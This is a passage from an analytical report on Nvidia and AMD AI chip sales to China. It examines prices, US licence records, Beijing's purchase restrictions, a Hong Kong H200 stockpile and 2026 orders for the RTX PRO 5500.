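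A third price is for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia plans to deliver from early 2027. *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), a report from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, lists 84 GB of graphics memory for the card. If the limit in Intel's notice applies to the card, its bandwidth must be below 1,400 GB/s.

| | L20 | H20 | RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $7,000 | $13,000 | $11,400 |
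| Price per GB of memory | $146 | $135 | $136 |
| Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $8,100 | $3,250 | At least $8,100 |

Price follows memory capacity more closely than it follows bandwidth. This makes some sense for companies that run large models, because capacity determines which models fit on a chip and how many users it can serve at once. But the pattern could be a coincidence, because it rests on only three chips, with prices from different years and one price inferred from a ratio. The 141 GB version of the H20 would be a good test, since it would cost about $19,000 at the same price per gigabyte.

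### Other reasons to buy an H20

Nvidia's software gave Chinese developers a reason to prefer its chips even when rival chips had better specifications. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Developers often describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code to its chips.

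Many buyers also had no real alternative to Nvidia. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, about a fifth of the number of Nvidia chips that reached China legally. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly gets fewer than half of its chips at this level of technology to work, compared with 90 percent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's larger sales therefore do not show that buyers preferred the H20 to the 910B by five to one.

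Chinese buyers probably made some purchases early because they feared new limits. The US government had restricted the H800 only seven months after its launch, so they had reason to expect the same for the H20. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025 came almost entirely in the ten weeks before the licence requirement of 9 April. That is about $450 million a week, compared with an average of about $260 million over the previous year, and Nvidia said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model may also have increased demand. After its release in January, companies rushed to offer it to their own users, and the H20 can do that work.

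A company with access to smuggled or rented uncapped chips could use them for training and buy H20s to run its models. Its H20 purchases would then be weak evidence of how well the H20 trains models.

The best evidence of how the H20 competes with uncapped chips comes from outside China. If customers elsewhere had wanted the H20 at a good price, Nvidia could have sold them its stock and would have had little reason to take the $4.5 billion charge after April 2025. There was some demand, as Nvidia reported selling about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China in the quarter to July 2025. But most buyers who could get an H100 or H200 apparently had little use for the H20. Even at half the price of an H100, it probably didn't appeal to them because of the cost of installing so many slower chips.

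### Beijing's pause on H20 purchases

The US licence requirement stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025. Sales did not recover after Washington agreed in July to allow them again, even though Chinese companies still wanted the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, these companies had ordered around 700,000 H20s, worth $8.4 billion to $9.8 billion.

In August 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told large technology companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause new purchases of the chips. It cited the risk that they contained tracking features or backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did.

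The US side was also unsettled, as Fortune (2025) reported that by late August the government had not issued a regulation for its planned 15 percent share of H20 revenue. Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, at most 2.5 percent of that estimate.

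According to VectorShift, Nvidia blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China for the missing orders. Losing orders to competitors would be evidence about the H20's usefulness, since it would mean buyers had found something better for the money. But nearly all of the fall reflects policy, because Chinese chips cannot have improved enough in three months to replace almost all H20 purchases, particularly when Huawei could not meet demand.

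Nvidia's market share is a poor guide for the same reason. Blablová and Rahman put its share of China's AI compute at 90 percent before the export controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped to 50 percent. He has since described Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips as effectively nothing (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). But Chinese data centres still run on the Nvidia chips companies had already bought.

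### Licences for 879,868 chips

On 19 November 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that companies and the Commerce Department normally keep confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

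The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the following buyers and includes purchases made through their subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
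| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These add up to 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for about 308,000. The repeated 75,000 looks like a ceiling on how many chips one maker could sell to one buyer under a licence. ByteDance and Tencent each received that amount from each maker. A ride-hailing company such as DiDi is unlikely to need exactly as many AI chips as Alibaba, so the figures mostly reflect US policy. The amounts for Baidu and BYD may be closer to what they wanted.

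The 3.4 million chips requested in the applications are a better but still rough sign of demand. Applying costs far less than buying, and a company that expects the government to approve only part of its request has a reason to ask for more.

The records, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped". If they were all H200s and MI325Xs and had reached China, they would have added at least 976,000 H100-equivalents by compute, about a third of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies already had. Counting them would therefore seriously overstate China's computing power.

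### The stockpile in Hong Kong

A US licence lets Nvidia export a chip, but the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to import it. The Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them.

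The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Reuters reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That would be only $4,000 per chip, so most of the stockpile cannot have come from that quarter's sales. Nvidia may still own many of the chips, or it may have recorded their sale in another quarter or region.

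The licences do not quite cover the stockpile either. At least 300,000 of the 879,868 approvals were for AMD chips, which leaves at most 579,868 for Nvidia, fewer than the estimated stockpile of 600,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have issued more licences after May, or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, could be too high.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. She also said Nvidia's forecast included no such sales. The forecast alone would be weak evidence that sales had stopped, because in August Nvidia had assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China for the quarter that then brought in $2.4 billion of it.

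Those sales made up only 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia can therefore give up its licensed sales to China with little effect on its business, and the halt is not evidence that Chinese companies no longer want the H200.

Prices on the unofficial market suggest that Chinese buyers want the H200 badly. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, according to AsiaOne. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had released better chips in the meantime, so the increase must reflect scarcity and growing demand for AI computing.

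EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the server price was a quotation, not a confirmed sale. It also reports a lower price from a public tender in October, when Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 plug-in cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $66,000. Eight such cards would cost 3.5 million yuan, and the quoted server costs 1.7 times that. The server version of the chip is faster and the quotation includes other equipment, but a large part of the difference may be the seller's margin.

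Two prices from the same market at the same time give a better idea of what buyers value. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, about 3.3 times the H200 price. If those were B300s, each chip had 2.3 times the H200's compute at 8 bits, 3.5 times its TPP and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. Buyers were apparently willing to pay more for compute, including the Blackwell chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic. Part of the premium may also cover the greater risk of smuggling a chip that no Chinese company can get a licence for.

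Beijing's rules suggest that officials considered Nvidia's chips hardest to replace in training. AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running models. Tencent and ByteDance had described similar plans, using Huawei chips to run models and Nvidia chips to train them, according to Blablová and Rahman.

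The same division of work helps explain why Beijing could turn away the H20 with less harm to its companies. The H20 has less compute than the H200 and is best at running models, which officials thought Chinese chips could do well enough.

### Similar cards, opposite demand

Chinese companies largely ignored the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, then ordered millions of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, a year later. The 5500 performs about as well as the 6000D, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet iNews24. Both cards have 84 GB of graphics memory, and Nvidia designed both to comply with the US limits.

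In October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than three million RTX PRO 5500s on order, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, worth about $68 billion at the same price. That is more than Huang's 2025 estimate of $50 billion a year for the entire Chinese market for data-centre AI chips.

The hardware explains little of this change. 권 reports that Chinese buyers had considered the 6000D too expensive for its performance, but its price in China doubled after Nvidia stopped making it. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) adds that companies held back in 2025 because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful chips. By late 2026 they had mostly given up that hope and were still short of computing power.

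The orders also overstate how many cards the companies need. Nvidia has told customers it cannot guarantee to fill them. One source told Reuters that partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, and another put Nvidia's maximum worldwide production for 2027 at three million cards. A company that needs 10,000 cards and expects a tenth of its order has a reason to order 100,000. If every buyer reasoned this way, orders for six million cards would reflect a need for 300,000 to 600,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites an even lower estimate of Nvidia's deliveries, equal to about 60,000 cards.

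Some of the demand is real. 권 reports that Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 of the cards, which would cost about $228 million at the reported price. The company warned investors that supply shortages and foreign export rules could delay or reduce the delivery. Its disclosure is better evidence of demand than a large order from an anonymous customer, because a listed company has more to lose by announcing a purchase it does not intend to complete.

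Stan reports that buyers want the cards mainly for running models, which is more informative than how many they ordered. The companies evidently expect a card with slow memory and no NVLink to be useful for this, at least when they cannot get enough of anything better. They have not yet been able to test this at scale, because Nvidia planned to send the first samples in December 2026 and start commercial deliveries in early 2027.

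The new US licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies could further increase demand for compliant cards. If Chinese companies can rent fewer uncapped chips abroad, they will have more reason to buy compliant cards at home, even if the cards are no more useful than before. The October orders came before the requirement took effect on 19 November, although some buyers may have anticipated it.
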